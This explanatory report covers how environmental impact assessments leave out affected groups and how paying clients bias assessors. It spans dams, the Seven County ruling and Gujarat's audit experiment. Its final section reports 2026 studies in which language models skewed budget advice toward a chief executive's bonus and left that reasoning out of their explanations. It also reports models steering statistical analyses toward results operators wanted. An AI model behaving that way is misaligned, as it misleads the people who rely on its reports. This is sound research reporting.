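The boundary of an assessment can also affect whether a project looks worthwhile. Dams in northern Nigeria supply the Kano River Project, an irrigation scheme, but reduce the floods that downstream farmers, herders and fishers rely on. Economists whose work the World Commission on Dams cites valued the irrigation at $1.73 per 1,000 cubic metres of water, or 4 cents after operating costs. The floodplain produced $32 from the same amount of water. Not all the water held back would have produced that much, so the economists also simulated the floods. They found that building all the planned dams and irrigation schemes would cause a net loss of about $20 million, whereas an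 assessment limited to the irrigated fields would have recorded a small gain.

Some of these groups were left out because no one foresaw the harm to them. A consultant who doesn't foresee the collapse of a fishery won't list the fishers. In the commission's survey of 87 dams, planners did not anticipate nearly 60 percent of the effects on ecosystems. The share fell from about 79 percent for dams of the 1950s to 36 percent for those of the 1990s, which suggests that environmental assessment helped, although the 1990s group contained only 12 dams.

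Power also affects who gets left out. Villagers in a valley can delay a reservoir by refusing to leave, but people downstream have no comparable way to delay it. They also tend to live far apart, and many of their losses begin only after the dam is finished.

### Seven County and separate projects

Lawsuits in the United States have often pushed agencies to widen the boundary of their assessments, but on 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to keep that boundary narrow. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, bound for refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, approved the railway in 2021. The board's impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, according to extracts from the ruling in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to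 Administration*. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the board had not properly analysed the effects of extra drilling in the basin and extra refining on the coast. An appeals court agreed and cancelled the approval, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none.

Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that under the new rule an agency must analyse the effects of the project it is deciding on. It need not analyse those of a project that is separate in time or place, or of one that other people would build and the agency has no authority over. Judges decide whether the agency has that authority, but they must defer to the agency on where one project ends and another begins. Distance alone doesn't put a harm outside the scope. For example, the Court said that run-off that harms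 fish many miles down a river may still count.

Suppose cheap electricity from a dam would lead another company to build an aluminium smelter. The agency that licenses the dam could probably leave the people who would breathe the smelter's fumes out of its assessment. Leaving out the villages that fish below the dam would be harder to justify, because the dam itself would reduce their catch. But a judge would now be less likely to object if the agency stopped studying the river halfway to the sea.

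Delay and cost are two arguments for a narrow scope. More than three years after the board approved the railway, construction hadn't begun. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the 1970 law had become "a judicial oak that has hindered infrastructure development", according to The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). Driggs, Thomas and Granier, in *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, mention an Alaskan gold mine that reviews and lawsuits delayed for 17 years. All three lawyers have worked for mining interests, and one very slow case doesn't show what is typical.

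The remoteness of the harm is a better argument, because the board doesn't regulate drilling or refining, and a railway that serves the public can't refuse to carry oil. Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They thought the board had no legal power to reject the railway because of harm from the products it would carry, so it didn't have to study that harm. On this view, an agency shouldn't spend years on information it can't use. But Congress, the state of Utah and people living near the refineries could still use the information, and disclosure to the public is one of the law's purposes.

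Critics also doubt that the drilling was separate from the railway. The appeals court had called more oil production the railway's "undisputed purpose." Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) agrees that a review should start from the proposed project, but disputes what the Court concluded from that. The same blog's earlier post, *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024), points out that someone sued for causing an injury usually remains liable even when another person's foreseeable act contributed to it. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* adds that if the board had rejected the railway, owners of oil rights in the basin could have sued over their lost income. The Court would then have accepted much the same chain of causes that it rejected for pollution. A defender of the ruling could reply that letting someone sue takes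 much less work than studying every oil well and refinery.

The ruling also treats benefits and harms differently. It counts jobs and economic development in the basin as benefits of the railway, and presumably much of that would come from drilling more oil. A table of affected groups that followed the ruling would therefore show a gain for oil workers but leave out the people living beside the new wells.

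The Court expected other agencies to review the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence for this and didn't consider that Congress and agencies may exempt more projects from review. They also think the ruling makes it harder to distinguish separate projects from segmentation, the illegal practice of splitting one project into pieces so that each looks harmless. In February 2025, the White House's environmental council had already told agencies to avoid the term "cumulative effects" when rewriting their own rules. If agencies follow both the ruling and the council's instruction, every impact statement could omit the harms that several projects cause together. Kranz and Perls expect that heavily shortened reviews could provoke more lawsuits, so the ruling may save less time than the Court hoped.

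### Legal definitions of "affected"

People inside the boundary can still be left out if they have no legal title to the land they use. The World Commission on Dams found that at the Grand Coulee dam in the United States, Tarbela in Pakistan, Aslantas in Turkey and Tucuruí in Brazil, only people with legal title received compensation for lost land and livelihoods. Families who farmed by custom, or grazed animals and gathered firewood on common land, got nothing for those losses. They were often the poorest people in the area.

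Residence and citizenship rules can also exclude affected groups. About a fifth of the people displaced by the Kao Laem dam in Thailand were Karen, an ethnic minority. Officials ruled them ineligible for resettlement because they had no residence permits. The Kaptai dam in what is now Bangladesh displaced 100,000 Chakma people, and 40,000 of them left for India. By 2000 neither they nor their children had become Indian citizens, so a similar rule could exclude them if India built a dam where they had settled.

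The displacement figures for Kao Laem include the Karen, but listing a group does not ensure that its losses are counted. An assessor can count people correctly and then apply a rule that values their losses at zero. An AI system could do the same if it were instructed to value only land with a registered owner.

Rules that require land title make it easy to reject speculators' claims using a land register. But a census on a fixed date, with neighbours as witnesses, would also exclude late arrivals, and would include tenants and herders.

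### Losses that an average hides

After the Tucuruí dam closed, the total fish catch on that part of the river tripled to 4,700 tonnes a year because a large new fishery developed in the reservoir. The catch downstream kept falling. An assessment that treated all fishers as one group would show a big improvement and hide the losses downstream, which fell on different people from those who gained.

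The same thing happens inside households. Consider a hypothetical family that earns $2,000 a year, with $1,400 from a field in the husband's name and $600 from wild plants that the wife gathers and sells. The developer gives the husband a better field that earns $2,200, but the new village has no forest where the wife can gather plants. The household's income rises by 10 percent even though the wife has lost all of her own income.

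Real resettlement schemes have made similar mistakes. Among the Gwembe Tonga of what is now Zambia, women traditionally held land. The British officials who built the Kariba dam recognised only men as owners, so the women lost their land without compensation. In South Africa, the Gariep and Vanderkloof dams forced farm workers to leave. About 30 percent of households headed by men followed their employers to new farms, compared with 15 percent of those headed by women. Three quarters of the households headed by women lived beside the highways for more than a year.

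National averages can hide minorities too. Tribal people make up about 8 percent of India's population but 40 to 50 percent of those displaced by development projects, according to the World Commission on Dams. That makes a tribal person roughly 8 to 12 times as likely to be displaced as anyone else in India. Saying that a dam will displace "0.01 percent of the population" would be accurate but would hide this difference.

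Assessors can deal with this by reporting women, tenants and minorities separately, and by counting heads if they then add up the harm scores.

### Future people and animals

People who haven't been born can't attend a hearing, and assessments often end before their losses begin, as in most of the mine statements that Singh and colleagues examined. Even when an assessment includes later generations, economists usually discount their losses. At 4 percent a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $20,000 today. The usual defence, that $20,000 invested now would grow to $1 million by then, works only if somebody invests the money and keeps it for the people who will suffer the damage.

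Assessments cover animals, but mostly as species or populations. Some salmon pass eight large dams on their way up the Columbia River. Between 5 and 14 percent of the adults die at each dam, or 34 to 70 percent over all eight. A hatchery has largely maintained the number of salmon below Grand Coulee, so a consultant who measured only the population might report little harm there. Counting fish cannot settle whether a salmon's death is also a harm to that salmon, because that is a question about values.

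Adding animals to the list of stakeholders wouldn't settle which projects are bad for them, since some animals benefit. At least 70 percent of the world's South African shelducks, a kind of waterfowl, moult at 23 sites in South Africa, and 21 of those are large reservoirs. People have to represent the ducks and the salmon, which can't correct an advocate who misjudges what is good for them.

### Giving affected people a larger part

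The people planners miss are often the first to know it, so the obvious remedy is to involve them early. The World Commission on Dams reports fewer injustices and better resettlement where developers negotiated compensation with the people affected. At the Mubuku III hydropower project in Uganda, meetings with local councils led the developer to move the canals so that they displaced fewer people. At Itá in Brazil, a long campaign won residents an agreement under which they managed their own resettlement.

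This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from examples rather than a controlled comparison. Developers who agree to negotiate might have treated people better anyway. A well-organised community may also get more than a scattered one, whatever the procedure.

Some Indigenous nations go further and do the assessment themselves, which lets them decide what counts as an impact. Māori teams did part of this work for the New Zealand statements described earlier. In British Columbia, the Squamish Nation ran its own assessment of the Woodfibre gas export terminal and approved the project in 2015 with its own conditions. One condition gave the nation a say over the cooling system, and the nation chose air cooling instead of seawater because of concerns about marine life. Also in 2015, the Tsleil-Waututh Nation, near Vancouver, published an assessment of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline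 expansion and refused its consent. The federal government approved the expansion anyway, and it opened in 2024. The two cases suggest that an Indigenous-led assessment can improve a project when the developer has agreed to be bound by it, but may not stop one that a government is determined to build.

A grievance mechanism, or formal way to complain, can help people who were missed at the start. After Sardar Sarovar, the World Bank created an Inspection Panel in 1993 to investigate complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. Its first case was the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, which the Bank withdrew from in 1995. But the panel can't order the Bank to do anything, and people can use it only if they know it exists and feel safe complaining.

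Many projects also have their own complaints procedures. The World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014) set out to rate these procedures, along with consultation and resettlement, in 59 projects. But the reviewers were Bank specialists who worked from project documents and asked Bank staff for any further information they needed. This method is likely to miss people who never managed to complain.

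Open public comment is cheaper and can catch an omission before construction. Anyone who reads the draft can point out that it omits herders, and the authority can check. But people need enough time to respond and a document they can read. In 2025, the US Department of the Interior announced a procedure for finishing the impact statements of some energy projects in 28 days, with limited comment. A family that spends half the year away with its animals could easily miss the whole process. An AI system might suggest groups for officials to contact, but the officials would still have to find those groups and listen to them.

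### Why consultation can also fail

Consultation often comes too late. Once a developer has chosen a dam's site and height, villagers can discuss only the size of their compensation. The developer may also consult the wrong people. A meeting of landowners or male heads of households won't reveal much about what tenants or wives stand to lose, and may give the impression that the whole village agreed.

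People can't bargain freely under threat, so a record of meetings held under threat would be worthless as evidence of consent. When the Tonga resisted removal for the Kariba dam, the authorities shot and killed eight of them. The World Commission on Dams reports that about 376 Maya Achi people died during the evictions at the site of the Chixoy dam in Guatemala.

Even a genuine agreement helps an affected group only if the other side keeps it. At Tarbela, about two thirds of the 96,000 displaced people qualified for new farmland, but one province supplied less than it had promised, and about 20,000 people received none. On the Missouri River, the US government justified a series of dams partly by promising to irrigate 87,000 hectares of Indigenous land. The dams took about 142,000 hectares of the Indigenous nations' best land, and the government dropped the irrigation plan when the project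 was nearly finished.

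## How the paying client influences the assessor

A developer that wants to flood a valley usually hires the consultant who counts the families living there. The developer can bias the assessment in its favour (consultant capture) without bribery or lying. *The Role of Private Environmental Consulting Firms in CEQA Review* (Lynch, Van de Water and Murray, 2005), a report for San Francisco's city legislators, describes two of the simpler methods. (CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's version of the 1970 federal law.) A developer could pick a firm that is likely to view the project favourably, or make payment or future work depend on the findings. Interviews in several countries suggest that developers have other methods too.

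### How a client gets the answer it wants

The choice of firm can bias an assessment even if every consultant is honest. Suppose five consultants would forecast that a dam will cut the fish catch by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the true figure is 30. The developer has read their earlier reports and hires the one who will say 10. Nobody has lied or put pressure on anyone, but the forecast is a third of the true loss. Ethics training wouldn't help, because the consultant believes the figure. Picking one of the five at random would give the right answer on average, though the forecast for a particular dam could still be 10 or 50 percent.

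Once a consultant has the job, the hope of more work can influence the findings. For *Consultants, the Environment, and the Law*, Owen (2019) interviewed 58 people, nearly half of them consultants, mostly about the clean-up of polluted land in Massachusetts and the assessment of projects in California. A lawyer for Californian developers said that consultants who don't meet expectations are "never going to see another referral". The lawyer described this as a way to get good, professional work, and it may be, but it would also put pressure on a consultant whose thorough report was unwelcome to the client.

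Clients can also influence assessors by withholding payment. *Deciding over nature* (Williams and Dupuy, 2016) is a review of research on corruption in EIA, written for U4, an anti-corruption centre in Norway. It cites a study of mining in Guatemala, where companies pay consultants' costs in advance and their wages after the report is complete. Companies often delay the second payment or never make it, which gives them a lot of influence over the report's content.

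Even an adequate fee may not buy much fieldwork. *Critical challenges to consultants in pursuing quality of Environmental and Social Impact Assessments* (2015) draws on a review of 39 reports and interviews with 22 officials, consultants and staff of non-governmental organisations in Cambodia. A full assessment cost $80,000 to $150,000, which the researchers thought was enough. But interviewees said that firms protected their profits by dropping tests of air or water, limiting public hearings or using recent graduates instead of experts. They also said that a full assessment needs more than a year to cover both the wet and dry seasons, but the average was about seven months. For one coal-fired power station, consultants did all twelve parts of the study in February and March, during the dry season.

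Developers in Cambodia also controlled what the consultants knew. Some were reluctant to share a project's master plan or feasibility study and complained that the consultants were prying into business secrets. Consultants can't say much about how a dam will affect the river downstream, for example, if they don't know when it will release water.

A client who sees drafts can change the wording after the analysis is finished. In Peru, according to research that Williams and Dupuy cite, mining companies took flash drives into the ministry and helped officials edit impact studies. Outsiders can seldom trace such changes. In *Evaluating Pro-Project Bias in EIA*, Jones, Garratt and Barker looked for signs of bias in the impact statement for a Trump golf development in Britain. The statement predicted a net loss of biodiversity in one chapter and a positive effect on the diversity of wildlife in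 another. It also described the Trump Organisation as "attracted to locations of outstanding natural beauty", which sounds promotional, but a reader can't tell whether the consultant or the client wrote it.

The cheapest way to produce an assessment is to reuse an old report. Williams and Dupuy interviewed 16 people involved in environmental impact assessment in Albania, some of whom described consultants pasting in sections from earlier assessments. One report listed a bird that could not have been at the site. Copying mainly saves money, but it also suits a client who only wants a permit, because a copied report is unlikely to include harms specific to the new site.

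### What interviews can't establish

Interviews can't show how common capture is or how much it changes a typical forecast. In Cambodia, several interviewees said that the consultant's fee included an unofficial payment for approval, and one firm was reportedly asked for $20,000 of its $150,000 fee. The researchers had no proof and decided on ethical grounds not to investigate. Williams and Dupuy thought bribery and collusion were possible in Albania but also found them hard to prove.

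Bad reports can have innocent causes too. Many of the Cambodian consultants had trained in social science or mapping, and few knew much about water, waste or air pollution. A team like that could miss a serious harm even if the client did nothing to influence it.

People also tend to judge their own profession kindly. Thirty-five people who work in EIA, 23 of them consultants, answered a questionnaire from Jones and colleagues. They identified the developer as the main source of bias and reported pressure on practitioners, but on the whole did not consider bias a major problem.

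Interviews and records give conflicting evidence about Massachusetts's programme for cleaning up polluted land. The state lets licensed private consultants decide when a site is clean enough, and audits only some of the sites. Everyone Owen interviewed called the programme a success, mainly because it had greatly sped up the work. But Owen also reports that Miriam Seifter, a legal scholar who had reviewed the state's audits, concluded that the consultants routinely allowed departures from the rules, sometimes at serious risk to people's health. The interviewees replied that most of the disagreements were about how thoroughly to investigate a site. Settling this would require going back to test the soil rather than doing more interviews.

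### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with follow-up measurements in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment is the strongest test of what happens when assessors stop depending on the companies they assess.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required the most polluting kinds of factory to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of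 a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- **Choice.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
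- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Rechecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

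The other 240 plants kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Soot readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

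Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot, meaning fine particles from a boiler's chimney, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. It was convenient to invent a reading just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, because that kept the plant out of trouble without looking implausibly low. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, although a suspicious number of readings still fell in that range.

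The false reports seem to have come mainly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest people. Duflo and colleagues tested whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors by looking at audit firms that worked under both systems at once, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The evidence from comparing these firms' reports directly with the engineers' measurements is weaker, because the estimated improvement was still fairly large but could have been due to chance.

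The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28 percent. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme 1 percent of readings.

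Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the penalties explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity less than 10 percent of the time when inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but more than 70 percent of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the board was willing to punish the worst offenders. An honest impact statement may achieve less where the authority will approve the dam anyway.

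### Which changes mattered, and what happened next

The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the researchers tested them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak by itself. With only a higher fee, auditors could keep the money and go on inventing readings. With only rechecks, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor find customers. With only random assignment, the fee might not cover the measurements. There is separate evidence for paying auditors for accuracy, which started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution jumped at that point at plants in the new system, with no similar jump at the other plants, though something else could have changed at the same time.

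In each year of the experiment, around 30 percent of the plants filed no audit, and even an honest auditor can't help with those plants. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers who did the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat kept much of the new system. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, says the board approved changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. The changes included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie doesn't list pay for accuracy among them. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. J-PAL doesn't say whether the audits have stayed accurate, so the statewide scheme has much weaker evidence behind it than the original experiment.

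India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that these rules also assign auditors at random and bar those with financial, family or professional ties to a project. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, on the legal blog Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in how the rules divide authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

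### From pollution readings to forecasts

Auditors in Gujarat measured pollution that already existed, so an engineer could remeasure it ten days later. Nobody can check a forecast of the fish catch below a dam until years after the consultant has been paid, and even then a wrong forecast may have been honest. Client pressure could distort forecasts more than measurements, since forecasts leave more room for judgement and the consultant is less likely to get caught. The Gujarat results can't confirm that, or show how much of the optimism in the American mine forecasts came from client pressure.

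Duflo and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in India's EIA system. They quote a former environment minister: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

An authority could recheck the measurements in an impact assessment much as in Gujarat. It could send surveyors back to a random fifth of the villages where a consultant had counted households, or of the places where the consultant had looked for fish. A recount at Sardar Sarovar might have exposed the missing families before construction started. To check the forecast, the authority could give the same data to another consultant, chosen at random, and compare the results. A big difference wouldn't show which consultant was right, but officials would learn that the forecast depended on who made it.

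### The case for a consultant on the inside

A consultant who works for the developer sees the plans while they are still easy to change. The consultant can suggest moving an access road away from a wetland before anyone has bought the land, whereas an outside reviewer may not see the route until the developer has settled on it. Developers may also be more open with someone they have hired.

Owen found some support for this more favourable view. Many of the consultants interviewed saw themselves as environmentalists or as neutral go-betweens, and some regulators said they relied on consultants' practical advice when revising rules. Honesty can also be good for business. A client's representative told Owen that the best firms had earned regulators' trust, and that firms that only tried to get a project through were less valuable. A developer who expects a strict agency review, and perhaps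 a lawsuit, has good reason to pay for a report that will withstand both.

A lawyer for an environmental group disagreed and said they had never seen a consultant express an opinion that differed from what the client was pushing for. Owen, who once worked for a consulting firm, also warns that the findings come from two politically liberal states and may not apply elsewhere. A reputation for honesty is worth most where somebody checks the work. In Gujarat's usual system, leniency seems to have been more profitable than honesty, although the economists found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even there.

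If a consultant persuades the developer to move a road, the published statement may describe only the better route, so reviewers who read it will underestimate what the consultant achieved. But the person who advises the developer doesn't also have to write the public assessment. An authority could choose somebody else to assess the final plans, though the developer would then have to pay for both.

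### Remedies compared

Governments have tried several ways to make assessors more independent. The Californian examples in the table are from 2005.

| Remedy | Example | What the client can still do |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved firms | San Diego County | Choose the most sympathetic firm on the list and offer it more work |
| Agency selects and hires the consultant | Santa Clara County | Withhold plans and data |
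| Independent experts review the report | The Netherlands | Choose and pay the consultant |
| Licences that officials can revoke | Albania | Choose and pay the consultant |
| Random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks | Gujarat (pollution audits only) | Offer a bribe, at a higher risk of discovery |

In 2000, at least 160 Californian cities and counties let developers hire their own consultants to draft assessments. By 2005, according to Lynch and colleagues, a larger and growing number prohibited it. When an agency hires the consultant, the developer still pays, but the consultant no longer depends on the developer for the next job. Lynch and colleagues found it hard to tell which approach worked best because so much depended on how well each place carried it out.

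Having a government agency choose the assessor doesn't help much when the government itself wants the project. San Francisco's public works department hires the consultants who assess its projects. In Cambodia, interviewees said that politicians and their associates often owned shares in the projects being assessed. The Cambodian government approved the assessment of the Kamchay dam in 2011, after builders had finished the dam, so a consultant chosen by that government would hardly have been more independent.

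Expert review lets specialists check the consultant's work without changing the consultant's contract with the developer. The Netherlands has a permanent independent commission that assembles a group of experts for each report and gives non-binding advice. Respondents to the questionnaire from Jones and colleagues rated review of the finished statement as the most effective remedy for bias, but most of them were consultants, who might prefer a remedy that doesn't affect how they get work.

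Review also does little good if nobody asks for it. In 2010, the Netherlands made the commission's review voluntary for simpler projects. Compulsory reviews fell from more than 250 in 2009 to about 50 in 2019, while voluntary reviews stayed at roughly the same number. Since 2024, Dutch law has required the commission's review only for plans, such as a regional wind power plan, not for individual projects.

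Licences and professional codes cost little, but they work only if they are enforced. Albania has thousands of licensed experts, and for years an applicant needed only a relevant diploma, a CV and about $75. The ministry can withdraw the licence of anyone who submits three poor assessments in a row, but Williams and Dupuy heard that it rarely or never does. Some of their interviewees also wanted a code of conduct. A code could give an honest consultant a reason to refuse a client's request for a change, but the client could then hire someone else.

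## Do AI analysts favour the party they work for?

In 2026 several groups of researchers tested whether language models favour the party they work for, even though models have no future contracts to win. Many did, but the size of the effect varied between models and depended heavily on the instructions from the operator, the person or firm that sets the model its task. Nearly all the tests used financial or statistical tasks, and none used an environmental or social assessment.

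### A bonus for the boss

The most direct test of client influence comes from *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), in which eight models from eight AI companies acted as financial adviser to a fictional manufacturer of cleaning chemicals. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the firm's operating income for the year reached $9.8 million. In half of the 5,757 trials the forecast was $9.84 million, enough for the bonus, and in the other half it was $9.77 million, which is $30,000 short.

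The model then recommended how much to spend on a project. In one version, dropping a research programme would save $75,000 and lift income above the target, but the firm would give up a product that might bring in more than $1 million a year. In another, the saving came from delaying an advertising campaign. The third version, a control, concerned a machine whose cost doesn't reduce that year's operating income, so the recommendation couldn't affect the bonus.

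Every version gave the same facts about each project, but two sentences in the model's instructions varied, which said whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The request also named the recipient. Every version told the model to be objective and to consider long-term value.

So and Imas recorded what share of the budget each model would cut. The table shows how much larger the average cut was when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe.

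| The model reports to | Extra cut when the bonus is at risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 |
| Board | 3.5 |
| External auditor | 4.3 |

Some extra cutting may be reasonable, because missing an income target can hurt a company whoever gets the bonus. The auditor's row estimates that part, and subtracting it leaves 3.8 points as the effect of working for the chief executive, or about $2,850 of a $75,000 budget. This estimate is imprecise, since a gap that large would turn up by chance about 6 times in 100 even if the reporting line made no difference. The evidence is a little stronger for the 4.2-point gap between the chief executive and the other two combined. In the version with the machine, the bonus had no detectable effect.

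A follow-up with four of the models gives stronger evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the chief executive got the bonus and 4.2 points when the other executive did, and all four models made the larger cut for the chief executive. So and Imas also tried a version in which nobody got a bonus and the firm would miss the income it had promised shareholders. The extra cut was then 13.6 points, about the same as for the chief executive's bonus.

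In another follow-up, So and Imas stated how much future value the firm would lose by dropping the research. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 7.8 points, but So and Imas had left out one model after seeing its results. With that model included, the gap was 4.2 points. Most of the 7.8 points came from models that reported to the auditor, which cut less when the bonus was at risk.

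The eight models differed a lot. When they reported to the chief executive, five made extra cuts of 9.5 to 18.8 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku made none. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests to include both kinds, so the five-to-three split is weak evidence about models in general. All eight are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The spread still matters because a developer free to choose the model could pick a compliant one, much as it can pick a sympathetic consultant.

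### Whether the models named the conflict

So and Imas say that the models often gave their advice without treating the bonus as a conflict of interest. They don't give an overall rate, and any rate would be unreliable because the three AI judges often disagreed about whether an answer had acknowledged the conflict. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With the bonus at risk, 41 percent of the explanations written for the auditor mentioned it, though mentioning it is different from naming a conflict. Some models openly gave the bonus as a reason to cut, which a reader can at least see and object to. One listed "securing the $250k CEO bonus" among the advantages of delaying the campaign.

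Other explanations gave the reader less information. One model's reasoning text included a calculation that dropping the research would earn the chief executive the bonus, followed by a statement that the bonus should not drive the decision. The explanation it sent to the chief executive recommended dropping the research because a leading chemist had left and profit margins were under pressure, but left out the bonus calculation. So and Imas caution that the omission doesn't show deliberate concealment, since the explanations are much shorter than the reasoning.

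The influence sometimes showed in the exact amount a model recommended. Cutting the research budget from $75,000 to $45,000 would free the missing $30,000. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended exactly $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials when the bonus was at risk and never when it was safe. Models reporting to the auditor did so in 13 of 320. An official could check impact assessments for a similar pattern, such as forecasts that cluster just below a threshold for significance.

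### Instructions to find a particular answer

An operator can also tell the model what to find. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much such instructions change an analysis. Their AI agents wrote and ran their own code on three datasets: one about whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, one about whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and one about television news and political views. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and the agents chose the rest, including which records to drop and which other factors to adjust for.

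Across 4,946 runs, the researchers used four models and five sets of instructions, which they call personas. One was neutral, one told the agent to doubt the hypothesis, and one told it to expect confirmation. The other two told it to search through many analyses for the one that best supported the hypothesis. The stronger of these included the words "I DONT CARE HOW" and told the agent not to mention this aim in its report.

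The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest search persona than under the doubting persona, by 34 percentage points in the television data and 66 in the programming data. The difference between doubting and expecting confirmation was modest, so an operator's opinion mattered much less than an order to look for support.

The researchers also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit every run. It read the complete record, including the code, and rejected analyses for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity.

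| Instructions to the agent | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Doubt the hypothesis | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect confirmation | 22% |
| Search for support | 53% |
| Search for support at any cost | 57% |

The audit narrowed but did not close the gap between the personas, and 43 percent of the analyses run under the most extreme instructions still passed. The auditor rejected 84 percent of these runs by Qwen3 Coder, an Alibaba model, but only 32 percent of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator whose analysis is rejected can also run it again. If each run independently has a 43 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 94 percent (1 − 0.57⁵), though a run that passes won't always support the hypothesis.

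Human analysts disagree too. When 29 teams of researchers studied the same red-card data for an earlier project, 20 found significant bias and nine did not. But an operator who wants a different answer from human teams has to hire different people, while one using AI agents only has to rewrite a few paragraphs. The AI auditor also saw everything the agent had done, which most authorities can't. An authority that receives only the final report would probably catch less.

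None of the three datasets came with a known right answer, so the shifts could in principle have been towards the truth. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, dealt with this by simulating prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others, for an average of about 4.2 percent by the end of the period.

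Fourteen models analysed the data under three versions of a request. The neutral version began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices". The other two began "I want to show that", followed by the claim that hospitals raised prices or that they did not. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates when the user wanted to show no rise. The pattern was similar when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

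The phrase "I want to show" changed these analyses a lot, while telling the agent to expect confirmation hardly mattered in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. One likely reason is that someone who writes "I want to show" is requesting a particular result, whereas the enthusiastic persona in that experiment also included an instruction to use sound methods. Bertran and colleagues had also specified the exact quantity to estimate, which left the agent fewer choices. A developer might easily type "show that the dam won't seriously harm fishing" without meaning to cheat.

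Allen and Peterson also report that the models with the most accurate neutral answers shifted the most. If so, choosing the best-performing model could make an assessment easier to steer. But part of this pattern may come from measuring each shift as a fraction of the neutral estimate. Suppose two models both lower their estimates by 2 percentage points, one from an accurate 4 percent to 2 and the other from a very inaccurate 20 percent to 18. The first estimate falls by half and the second by a tenth, so the accurate model appears to shift five times as much. There is good evidence that capable models shift, but less convincing evidence that they shift more than weak ones.

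### Preferences in the user's profile

A client's wishes can reach a model even if nobody asks for a particular result, because many AI systems store notes about their users. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Price of Agreement*. They asked eight models questions with known answers about company accounts. With each question, they included an invented profile of the user, with beliefs and past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer.

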